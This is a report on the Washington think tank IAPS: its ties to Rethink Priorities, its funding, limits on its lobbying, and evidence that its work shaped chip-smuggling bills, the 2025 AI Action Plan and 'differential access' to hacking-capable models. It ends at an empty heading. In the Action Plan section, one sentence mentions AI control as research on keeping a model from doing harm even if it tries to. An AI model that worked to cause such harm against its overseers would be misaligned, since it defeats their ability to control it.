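# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington: influence and reception

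## What is IAPS, who funds it, and how can its influence be traced?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a US think tank that studies how governments should deal with advanced artificial intelligence. Its staff publish reports, respond to federal agencies' requests for comment and brief officials in Congress and the executive branch. Much of the work concerns export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Since 2022 they have covered the advanced chips used to train and run AI models.

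IAPS began inside Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose followers use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. They concentrated at first on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, a Semafor article, Matsakis (2023) described how many of them had since turned to humanity's long-term future and what "superintelligence" might do to it. Donors close to the movement have become prominent backers of AI policy research in Washington, and critics of that network usually raise its funding first.

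IAPS is easily confused with the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a polling and advocacy group that the entrepreneur Daniel Colson launched in August 2023, a few weeks before IAPS's first publication. By October 2023, AIPI had met two dozen lawmakers, by its own count, and was planning to start formal lobbying. It told Semafor that its first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance. A newspaper story about an "AI policy institute" with a new opinion poll is almost always about AIPI.

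### Origin and legal status

Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis founded Rethink Priorities in 2018. It built up an AI governance and strategy team that became IAPS. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* presents IAPS as Rethink Priorities' own creation. According to Matsakis, IAPS began publishing in late September 2023. The oldest items on its publication list include one paper each on correcting AI models after release, open-sourcing highly capable models, and the smuggling of AI chips into China.

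Rethink Priorities was IAPS's fiscal sponsor for more than its first two years. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that takes in donations for a project, handles its administration and is legally responsible for it. In an account of its governance last revised in July 2025, IAPS wrote that Rethink Priorities' operations department met its needs and that IAPS was accountable to Rethink Priorities' board. The relationship may have been closer than the word "sponsor" suggests, because Rethink Priorities' accounts appear to treat IAPS more like a department than an outside project. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025), which covers 2024, lists outside projects such as Apollo Research and Epoch under "sponsored projects", but not IAPS. Instead, the accounts have a line for "AI Governance & Strategy" under core programs, next to animal welfare.

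IAPS separated from Rethink Priorities later than its public profile suggests. In November 2025, Marcus A. Davis, Kieran Greig and colleagues (2025) announced in *Rethink Priorities: 2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* that IAPS would become a fully separate entity in 2026. Both sides thought they could achieve more apart, partly because they needed different kinds of operational support. Rethink Priorities also planned a new AI strategy team for work outside the Washington policy debate. It is unclear exactly when the split took legal effect. IAPS's home page in November 2026 describes a think tank and mentions no parent, which is consistent with a completed split but doesn't prove it. IAPS did all its work up to the end of 2025, including its work on the chip bills in Congress, as part of Rethink Priorities.

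### People and research

Jenny Marron became executive director in the autumn of 2025. Marron had joined a year earlier as director of policy and engagement, after serving at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. IAPS's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director* also lists the rest of the senior team. Wildeford, the co-founder, moved to chief strategy officer. Amanda El-Dakhakhni leads the compute policy team, Zoe Williams runs daily operations as managing director, and Renan Araujo manages programs for training and convening people.

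The size of its staff is harder to establish. In its year-end letter, IAPS (2025) counted ten new staff that year, besides a fellowship for people entering AI policy. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, an entry in an online database, gives a headcount of 11 to 20 for December 2025. The IAPS team page had 36 portraits in April 2026, though some of those people may be affiliates or former fellows. The best guess seems to be a staff of 20 to 35, which is small for an organisation with ambitions in three policy fields.

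Those fields have changed since IAPS began. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* named three teams. One studied how an agency regulating advanced AI should work and how it could update its rules quickly. Another worked on compute governance, which uses control over computing power to influence AI development, and focused on what US chip controls had achieved and how to improve them. The third worked on international agreements and China. By November 2026, according to IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, the chip and international teams remained, as "Compute Policy" and "International Strategy". The regulation team had been replaced by "Frontier Security", which covers cyberattacks by autonomous systems, research on making AI secure, and preparation for AI-driven emergencies.

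IAPS has also changed how it describes its mission. At launch, the stated mission was to reduce risks from advanced AI. On its 2026 home page, IAPS describes equipping policymakers to "protect innovation while navigating high-magnitude risks and opportunities". The change was visible by March 2025, two months into the second Trump administration, when IAPS introduced itself to the White House as a group whose research "enhances national competitiveness and mitigates emerging risks". It is hard to tell from outside whether the staff's priorities changed or only the way they present them to a new government. The distinction matters for tracing influence because when a think tank adapts its language to an administration, some of the resemblance between its work and that administration's policy is not a result of its influence.

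### Money

The funding predates the IAPS name. Matsakis reported that Rethink Priorities received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 to study AI governance. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

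Open Philanthropy then recommended two grants to IAPS by name. The first was $2,916,898 for salaries and other operating costs, including the development of researchers, and its notice is undated. The notice for the second, $828,049 for the same purposes, refers back to "our January 2024 support", which almost certainly means the larger grant. The two grants total $3,744,947, but neither notice gives the number of years the money was to last, so an annual budget cannot be calculated from the total.

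Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave a smaller sum through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making program. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records $272,000 plus $300,000 in matching funds for 2025, with Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity. The same database lists a 2024 grant of $183,000. These figures are less reliable than the grant-maker's own because Longterm Wiki is a second-hand source and has errors elsewhere, such as giving 2024 as the year IAPS was founded.

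Based on these figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about 83% of the roughly $4.5 million in grants to IAPS. The list is surely incomplete, and any later grant would change the percentage, but Open Philanthropy is very likely the dominant donor. Rethink Priorities also reported holding $1,504,359 for AI governance and strategy at the end of 2024, about a seventh of its donor-restricted funds. That balance may well include part of the grants above, so adding it to them could count the same money twice.

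IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations. Its policy, in the version that dates from its time under Rethink Priorities, also rules out any funding "that we believe might compromise our intellectual independence" and lists philanthropic organisations and individuals as its only donors. The ban on for-profit money prevents chip makers and AI developers, which have large stakes in the rules IAPS writes about, from paying for its reports. But because the ban depends only on the donor's legal form, it would still allow donations from a foundation or wealthy individual with shares in an AI company, and it would allow a single foundation to provide nearly all of IAPS's funding. IAPS itself judges which funding might compromise its independence.

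### Channels to government and the limits on lobbying

A think tank has no formal power, so it works by influencing other people's decisions. Its analysts can brief congressional aides and officials in private, or testify before a committee if invited. They can publish a proposal detailed enough for an aide to turn into a bill. They can talk to reporters, whose stories officials read. The think tank can also train people who later take jobs in government, where they may use its ideas or contact its staff for advice.

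Agencies also seek advice publicly through requests for information (RFIs), which invite comments from anyone before an agency makes policy. IAPS has sent comments to the Defense Department, BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, among others. A typical example is IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), which it sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 14 March. It asked the administration to extend export controls to Nvidia's H20 chip, study ways of checking a chip's location after sale, and use fines for export violations to pay the whistleblowers who report them.

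Agency comments and reports have dates and texts that anyone can compare with later policy, but briefings mostly leave no public record. At its launch, IAPS announced that it would do both public and nonpublic work, some of it to meet decision-makers' immediate needs. The public record may therefore omit some of its most effective work, and outsiders cannot check what IAPS says about its nonpublic work.

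Tax law also limits Rethink Priorities, which is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code. Such a charity may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of its activities. Because "substantial" is imprecise, Congress let charities choose a fixed scale instead. A charity that chooses it may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends each year on its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. It may spend no more than a quarter of that allowance on appeals to the general public.

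Under the sliding scale, a charity that spends $4 million a year can spend up to $350,000 on lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $125,000). Rethink Priorities spent $20.4 million in 2024, enough to reach the $1 million ceiling if it had chosen the scale, but all its programs would have had to share that allowance. A separate IAPS with the same tax status would have a smaller allowance to itself.

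The law defines lobbying narrowly, however. Asking a senator's aide to support a particular bill counts, but commenting to BIS on a draft regulation doesn't, because a regulation is not legislation. A research report that analyses a bill is also exempt, even if it reaches a conclusion, as long as it gives readers enough facts to form their own view and doesn't urge them to contact their representatives. So is technical advice that a congressional committee has requested in writing. Most of what a policy think tank does fits these exceptions, so the limits affect how IAPS phrases its advice more than how much advice it can give.

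### Three grades of evidence

Claims about a think tank's influence rest on evidence of very unequal strength, and it helps to sort them into three grades.

The weakest evidence is an *own claim*, a statement by IAPS that it had an effect. In its letter for 2025, for instance, IAPS wrote that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan reflected its recommendations on location verification (technical checks on which country a chip is in) and that two chip bills incorporated its research. Staff may know things outsiders don't, such as which aide asked for a draft, but they also have a reason to present their work favorably, and the letter ends with an appeal for donations.

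A *match*, in which an earlier IAPS proposal resembles a later policy, is better evidence because anyone can verify both the texts and the dates. But it doesn't prove that the proposal influenced the policy. Suppose a think tank publishes a paper in March proposing that exporters register the serial number of every drone engine they sell, and in September a senator introduces a bill with exactly that registry. But a rival institute had proposed the registry the year before, and the senator's aide had already sketched the clause in February, after talking with customs officers. The paper may have supplied a cost estimate, given the senator something to cite at a hearing, or done nothing. The case for influence would be much stronger if the bill also copied an odd detail from the paper, such as a 45-day deadline that nobody else had suggested.

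IAPS's influence is hard to isolate because its ideas circulate among organisations that share funders and sometimes authors. Matsakis reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that IAPS had been coordinating with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a larger think tank that has also received Open Philanthropy money. Neither organisation answered Semafor's request for comment. When IAPS recommended location checks to the White House in 2025, it cited its own April 2024 report and a CNAS report from January 2025. Onni Aarne co-wrote both. If location checks later appear in a policy, one could credit the idea to Aarne and several colleagues with some confidence, but hardly to one institution over the other.

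The strongest grade is *acknowledged use*, where an official document cites IAPS or an official credits it. Even this can overstate IAPS's influence, since officials sometimes cite a report to support a decision they have already made. A lack of acknowledgment is only weak evidence that IAPS had no influence. Its comment to the White House included a boilerplate sentence allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution", so officials could have copied a whole paragraph into the AI Action Plan without crediting IAPS.

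## Did its research shape bills in Congress?

IAPS's boldest claim about Congress is that its research went into two bills against the smuggling of AI chips into China. According to its *2025 Year in Review*, the Chip Security Act incorporates its research on location verification, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act incorporates its research on a whistleblower program at BIS. Both bills at least match ideas that IAPS had put in writing before members of Congress introduced them. The claim is more convincing for location verification, because paying whistleblowers was already an established practice at another federal agency. The sponsors of the whistleblower bill named that agency as their model and didn't mention IAPS.

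### How many chips reach China?

Both bills rest on the assumption that smuggling is large enough to matter. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on IAPS's compute team, began trying to measure it in IAPS's first weeks. In October 2023, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird) described the routes smugglers could take and estimated how many chips they might move if buyers linked to China tried to smuggle on a large scale. At the time, IAPS believed smuggling was happening only "to a limited extent". The report ended by proposing six countermeasures.

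A joint paper with CNAS followed 20 days later. Tim Fist of CNAS led it and Grunewald co-wrote it, according to IAPS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, and it built on the IAPS report. It argued partly from the precedent of Russia, which received about $570 million worth of US chips from Hong Kong and mainland China in 2022 despite sanctions (CNAS 2023). Traders could presumably get chips into China through other countries in the same way.

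Grunewald and Fist returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. They combined public evidence with a probabilistic model, which estimates how likely different totals of smuggled chips are. According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, and that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of China's computing capacity for training AI, with a median estimate of 10%.

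That range is very wide, since smuggling would be a nuisance at 1% but would defeat much of the purpose of the export controls at 40%. The low end is close to what reporters had already documented. Three cases from 2024 alone involved nearly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have never been legal to sell in China. Higher figures depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. The estimate therefore supports the authors' call for better information more than it supports any particular number.

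Newer evidence suggests the low end was much too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that measures different chips by the computing power of an H100. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Epoch's figure covers more years than the 2024 estimate, so the two aren't directly comparable. Epoch also isn't a complete outsider, since Rethink Priorities has sponsored it. But indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and that part of the estimate doesn't depend on a model of undetected smuggling.

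Nvidia used to dispute that chip smuggling was a problem. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren confronted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, with earlier statements that the company had found no evidence of diversion to China. Huang denied having lied but conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He also maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone diverting them. His admission confirmed that smuggling happens, as IAPS had said since 2023, but not how many chips are smuggled.

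The June 2025 paper cannot have been a source for either bill, because both were already before Congress, but its recommendations matched them. IAPS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a summary of the paper, lists a whistleblower program, software-based location verification, and support for the White House's request for $313 million for BIS in fiscal year 2026. BIS had $191 million in 2025 and got a 23% increase, to about $235 million. IAPS can hardly take credit for the increase, since the White House had asked for more.

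### Paying people who report illegal exports

BIS has few ways to find out where chips go after a sale. In mid-2025 it had one export control officer to investigate violations across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025), an article in the legal publication Lawfare. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would address this by paying insiders for information.

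The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would let anyone with original information about a violation report it through a secure website, or anonymously through a lawyer. The person would not need to be American, which matters because so much of the smuggling happens abroad. The Commerce Department would then have 60 days to decide whether the report is credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation, which it should normally finish within another 180 days. It would have to update the whistleblower every 30 days. If the information led to a fine, the whistleblower could receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects. An employer who fired someone for reporting would have to reinstate them and give them double back pay.

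If a distributor illegally ships $5 million worth of servers, BIS can fine it up to twice the value of the transaction, or $10 million. If BIS collects the full $10 million, the award is between $1 million and $3 million. But if the distributor can pay only $2 million, the award shrinks to between $200,000 and $600,000, because it is a percentage of the money collected, not of the fine imposed.

In the largest case so far, the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC made more than 2.9 million AI chip dies that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei, which had ordered them through front companies. IAPS's February 2026 *Issue Brief* on the bill calculates that a $1 billion fine for this could have earned a whistleblower $300 million. The violation came to light only after a research firm took apart a Huawei chip.

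The program's main weakness is small foreign resellers. They do much of the smuggling, and BIS may need a foreign government's help to fine them. If BIS can't collect the fines, insiders have little reason to risk reporting. Grunewald considered this the most notable objection and replied that many of the companies involved are large server builders or distributors with business in the United States. That seems right, but it means the program would work best against larger companies, and smugglers could respond by relying more on small ones.

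Other objections have better answers. Someone who staged a violation to collect the reward would pay more in fines than they received, unless they could get their employer to pay the fines. On false reports, the bill would let Commerce bar people who repeatedly file reports that aren't credible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade group, has pointed out that its members already have anonymous internal reporting systems. IAPS replied that these systems offer much weaker incentives and noted that three-quarters of people who reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as whistleblowers in 2021 had tried internal channels first.

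### Who had the whistleblower idea?

The bill's obvious origin is the SEC's whistleblower program, which Congress created in 2010 and which also pays 10% to 30% of penalties. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 10 April 2025 and presented the SEC program as their model in *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips* (2025), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. The Treasury Department has had a similar program since 2020, and it has covered sanctions violations since 2022. Extending the idea to export controls was a small step that several people could have taken independently.

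IAPS supported paying whistleblowers out of export fines by 14 March 2025 at the latest, when it recommended this in a comment to the White House. The bill came 27 days later. It is unlikely that a Senate aide found the idea in a comment addressed to another branch of government and had an 18-page bill with a sponsor from each party ready within four weeks. If IAPS influenced the bill, it probably did so in private conversations. Its best-known texts on the subject all came too late. Grunewald's Lawfare article appeared on 16 June 2025, two months after the bill, and the issue brief came eight months after that.

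A detail in the Lawfare article also suggests that Grunewald was not closely involved in drafting the bill. He wrote that the program could get started before collecting any fines of its own because BIS already collects a median of $13 million in penalties a year. But under the U.S. Senate text, only fines that result from a whistleblower's information go into the program's fund, so ordinary penalties wouldn't help. The sponsors had instead arranged for BIS to pay the start-up costs from its existing budget. Someone who had helped write that clause would probably have mentioned it.

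IAPS also disagreed with the bill on what the fund could pay for. The Senate text lets BIS spend money left over after awards on general enforcement. In the issue brief, IAPS warned that this could tempt the agency to pursue unjust penalties to raise revenue, and recommended limiting the fund to awards and the program's core functions. IAPS could still have suggested the basic idea to someone in Rounds's or Warner's office, but this evidence makes it unlikely that IAPS supplied the design.

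In its brief, IAPS credits analysts at CNAS and American Compass, a conservative think tank, with recommending the same thing, along with the 2025 annual report of the US-China Commission, which advises Congress. IAPS doesn't say who made the recommendation first. Grunewald's work with CNAS makes that harder to determine, because both organisations can list a joint recommendation.

Later amendments to the bill may offer better evidence of influence. In February 2026, IAPS suggested very specific changes, down to replacing "pending" with "outstanding" in one clause. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended its version of the bill that April. If the amended text contains several of these small corrections, that would be far more persuasive than the general resemblance between the bill and IAPS's earlier proposals.

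### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would take a technical approach to the same problem by directing the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that go abroad. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, a Democrat. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists a companion bill by Senator Tom Cotton.

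IAPS is most interested in a mechanism that works by timing messages. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away (10 × 200 ÷ 2). If the server is in Singapore, such a reply shows that the chip isn't in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the delay could come from distance or from a congested network. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy. Otherwise a smuggler could ship the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply in its place.

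IAPS published further ahead of Huizenga's bill than it did of the whistleblower bill. Its April 2024 report on location checks came out 13 months before Huizenga's bill, and it repeated the recommendation to the White House two months before. Location checks are also more technical than a cash reward and have fewer well-known precedents in federal law, so congressional staff would have had more need of outside researchers to judge whether they could work. It is therefore fairly plausible that the April 2024 report contributed. However, CNAS has an equal claim, because its own report shares an author with IAPS's. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text proposed in July, refers to a "landmark server", but the phrase isn't specific to one author, since network engineers have long used "landmark" for the reference machines in this kind of measurement.

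The House Select Committee on China has given the bill a different origin. According to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026), the committee presented the act as a response to concerns in its own report on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer it accused of using Nvidia chips. The two accounts are compatible, since a committee investigation can convince members that they need a bill and their staff can then use a think tank's technical report to decide what to put in it.

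The bill has since moved away from location verification in the strict sense. An amendment that Huizenga drafted for the annual defense bill in August 2025 would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export (U.S. House, 2025). By March 2026, the bill required a mechanism that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that timed messages are only one of about four options in that version, and that Commerce would choose among them. The others include periodic on-site audits, and the July 2025 draft had also allowed US companies to certify that all their chips were accounted for. A further amendment from June 2026 starts with a government assessment of possible mechanisms (U.S. House, 2026). If Commerce chose audits, the law could take full effect without timed messages,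 and IAPS's research on location verification would have had little practical effect.

### Objections to tracking

Chip makers have opposed the bill, arguing that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may have been less worried. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". This is Foster's memory of a private conversation. He said that Nvidia never put it in writing, and the company did not respond to a request for confirmation.

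Nvidia's own products are better evidence that chips can be tracked. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that monitors chips across data centers and could indicate which country they are in. A year later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, it began requiring "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power) based outside the United States to use the tool to prove where their chips are. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, adds that engineers have demonstrated location checks on H100 chips using signal delay. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although a tool that works with cooperative customers might still fail against a determined smuggler.

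The industry's other argument is about trust. The association warned in mid-2026 that rushing "complex, costly, and unproven security features" into law could damage confidence in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Foreign buyers may well dislike hardware that reports its position to an American company or agency, and proof that the technology works would not address that concern. Nvidia has weakened this argument by imposing tracking on its own customers, but it could drop that policy if sales suffered, which it could not do with a law. Some other companies support the bill, including GeoComply, which sells location verification and so would benefit from demand for it.

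Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak. Its audits are "periodic", and a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. Rehman also objects that the mechanisms might not be required for up to a year. Both criticisms seem reasonable, and they apply mainly to the alternatives to location verification that lawmakers have allowed.

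### Credit and current status

Official acknowledgment of IAPS is hard to find. Rep. Tom Kean's office announced the House version of the whistleblower bill in *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (2025), which includes statements from six House members. None of them mentions a think tank, and neither do the findings at the start of the Senate bill. The House Select Committee on China published a long investigation of chip smuggling in April 2026. Its announcement, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), recommends four bills but doesn't name IAPS or either of the bills discussed here. If Congress has acknowledged IAPS's work, the acknowledgment is most likely in the footnotes of that investigation, hearing testimony or the papers of the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members. A citation there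 would raise the evidence to acknowledged use.

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, a vote that Rep. Bill Huizenga's office celebrated in *UNANIMOUS*. In July, senators planned to include it in their version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to an article reproduced by Sen. Jim Banks's office in *Tech* (2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the package on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will very probably pass if it stays in the final text. Faisal describes the act as requiring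 "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the Commerce Department will still have a choice.

The prospects of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act are less clear. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its own version unanimously in May, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). But the bill isn't one of the three measures that reporters have named as part of the defense package, and there is no sign that the full House has voted on it. If the House doesn't act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

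## Has it shaped executive policy, and have its people moved into government?

Several executive documents resemble earlier IAPS proposals, especially the AI Action Plan that the White House published on 23 July 2025. But the resemblances are mostly broad, and the White House left out many of IAPS's more distinctive ideas. Former officials have joined IAPS, but its published accounts of its fellows don't name anyone who left the institute for a new federal job.

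### The AI Action Plan

In its review of 2025, IAPS claimed that the AI Action Plan's parts on location verification and research priorities reflected its recommendations. Its comment to the White House science office, dated 14 March 2025, contains both ideas. The plan, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also has a closer match that IAPS didn't claim, on using intelligence agencies against chip smuggling. In the table, CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models.

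| Subject | IAPS's request, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling intelligence | Intelligence agencies map smuggling networks for BIS | Commerce works with intelligence officials on chip enforcement | Close |
| Testing models | A NIST center tests models for national security risks, with developers' cooperation | CAISI does this | Close |
| Location verification | A feasibility study of one technique and a pilot chip registry | Agencies explore "new and existing" features | Broad |
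| Research priorities | A list of AI security technologies in the national research plan | Interpretability, control and robustness in the same plan | Broad |
| Securing models | NIST standards for protecting model weights from the most capable attackers | Standards for high-security data centers, for military and intelligence use | Partial |
| Sharing threat information | A pilot program for AI developers | A center serving critical infrastructure | Partial |
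| Whistleblowers | A BIS program paid for by fines | Nothing | None |
| Chip controls | Extend them to Nvidia's H20 | New controls on parts of chipmaking equipment only | None |
| Cloud computing | Providers report sales to Chinese entities | Nothing | None |
| Legal status of the AI industry | Designate it a critical infrastructure sector | Nothing | None |

IAPS had in mind verifying a chip's location by timing its replies to a server. The White House mentioned neither that technique nor the registry. By July the Chip Security Act had been before Congress for two months, so officials could have taken the general idea of location verification from the bill, from CNAS or from IAPS.

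The research claim is about as strong. IAPS had asked the science office to include critical AI security technologies in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, and the White House promised to prioritize three topics there. IAPS had listed two of them, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail) and interpretability (the study of how models work inside), which it called "explainability". It hadn't listed the third, AI control (ways of keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to), under that name, but it had asked for work on the safety of AI agents. IAPS had also wanted new research centers at the Energy Department's laboratories, but the White House gave the lead to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

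The match on intelligence is more detailed. In both texts, the Commerce Department leads, the intelligence agencies help, and they work together to find where chips are being diverted. The White House also wanted more checks in high-risk countries that have no BIS export control officer. Grunewald had written about the shortage of these officers in June, but BIS would already have known about it.

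IAPS and the White House also used the phrase "AI Center of Excellence" for different things, so the shared wording can mislead. IAPS proposed a single body inside NIST to evaluate models and write standards. The "AI Centers of Excellence" in the White House plan are sites around the country where companies could try out AI tools quickly.

Some overlap was bound to happen anyway, because IAPS made more than thirty recommendations and most people in the field supported many of them, such as funding shared computing resources for academics. The White House received over 10,000 comments, according to R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, so IAPS was probably not alone in many of its requests. The plan's main text does not credit any commenter.

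The omissions are more informative, because IAPS was most specific on export controls, where the White House left out the whistleblower program, the chip registry, the H20 and the reporting of cloud sales. The administration then moved further from IAPS's position on chip sales. By mid-January 2026 BIS had a licensing policy for the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, and IAPS published a critique with "Weak Enforcement" in its title. Later that year IAPS was still asking the government to limit H200 licences.

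### Comments to other agencies

An agency is most likely to respond publicly to a comment when it finalizes a proposed rule, because it usually explains then how it dealt with the main objections. Two of IAPS's comments concerned BIS rules that were not yet final, and a change of administration disrupted both rulemakings.

IAPS commented on a proposal to make developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters report to BIS. It suggested a bigger role for outside evaluators, civil society groups and other public bodies. But the proposal carried out an executive order of President Biden's, which President Trump rescinded on returning to office. IAPS also commented on the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers with different access to US chips. IAPS wanted clear criteria for reaching the top tier, so that countries would have a reason to improve their own enforcement.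 Its comment was online by 12 May 2025, and the Commerce Department announced the next day that it would rescind the rule. The government therefore probably never officially answered either comment.

IAPS also commented on NIST's AI 800-1, draft guidance on how developers can prevent misuse of their models, and responded to a Defense Department request about defense contractors' use of AI. Any influence on the NIST guidance would be clearest in the changes between its drafts.

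In mid-2025 IAPS sent another response to Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who were seeking ideas for speeding up American science. The exchange shows that IAPS had a line of contact with Rounds, but it can't explain the whistleblower bill, which he had introduced that April.

### Differential access

IAPS has a better claim to originality with "differential access", a strategy for AI models that are good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The developer gives such a model to defenders earlier, or on easier terms, than to everyone else. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in the software that runs hospital networks. If the software's maintainer gets the model two months before the public does, the maintainer can find the flaw and send hospitals a patch before most attackers have an equally good tool. The advantage is temporary, and it does little for a hospital that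 can't install the patch in time.

The idea of differential access was circulating at IAPS by 2024, when Jamie Bernardi, one of its first fellows, worked on early-access agreements between AI developers and defense agencies. IAPS published its main report on the subject in 2025. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a follow-up that was online by 1 August, set out what the government could do. It opened with the Action Plan's encouragement of AI tools for cyber defense, so in this case IAPS was fitting its proposal to a policy the White House had just announced.

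The most striking match with IAPS's work on differential access came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities it considered too dangerous for public release. Anthropic gave about 50 industry partners access through a program called Project Glasswing, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. OpenAI runs a similar but broader program, Trusted Access for Cyber. Both programs are forms of differential access, though the companies don't call them that. The companies may not have got the idea from IAPS, since security researchers have long told software makers about flaws before telling the public, and a developer with a dangerous model has few other ways to make it useful.

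IAPS itself treats these programs as the industry's own initiatives. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a 2026 IAPS memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, called them important but too limited. Mythos cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which would make it too expensive for many utilities and hospitals. Glasswing's partners were mostly large technology companies, and federal agencies seemed less involved. Finding flaws faster could help attackers if the people running old systems couldn't fix them. The memo's main request was a federal strategy in which the White House would negotiate access for agencies, contractors and critical infrastructure operators.

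That request implies that the government had no such strategy in spring 2026, a year after IAPS's report. The White House did have a general Cyber Strategy, which the National Institute for Public Policy's *Cyber Threats and the New Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) dates to March. The memo came after the strategy and offered differential access as a way to carry it out. Of the two documents, only the 2025 report is early enough to have influenced the strategy.

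How long defenders keep their head start depends on how soon rivals catch up, and IAPS's estimates of that vary. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. *After Mythos*, another IAPS memo from the same spring, by Rosen and Covino, puts the gap at seven to eight months. If the gap is three months, a hospital with early access would have little time to use it.

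### Proposals after Mythos

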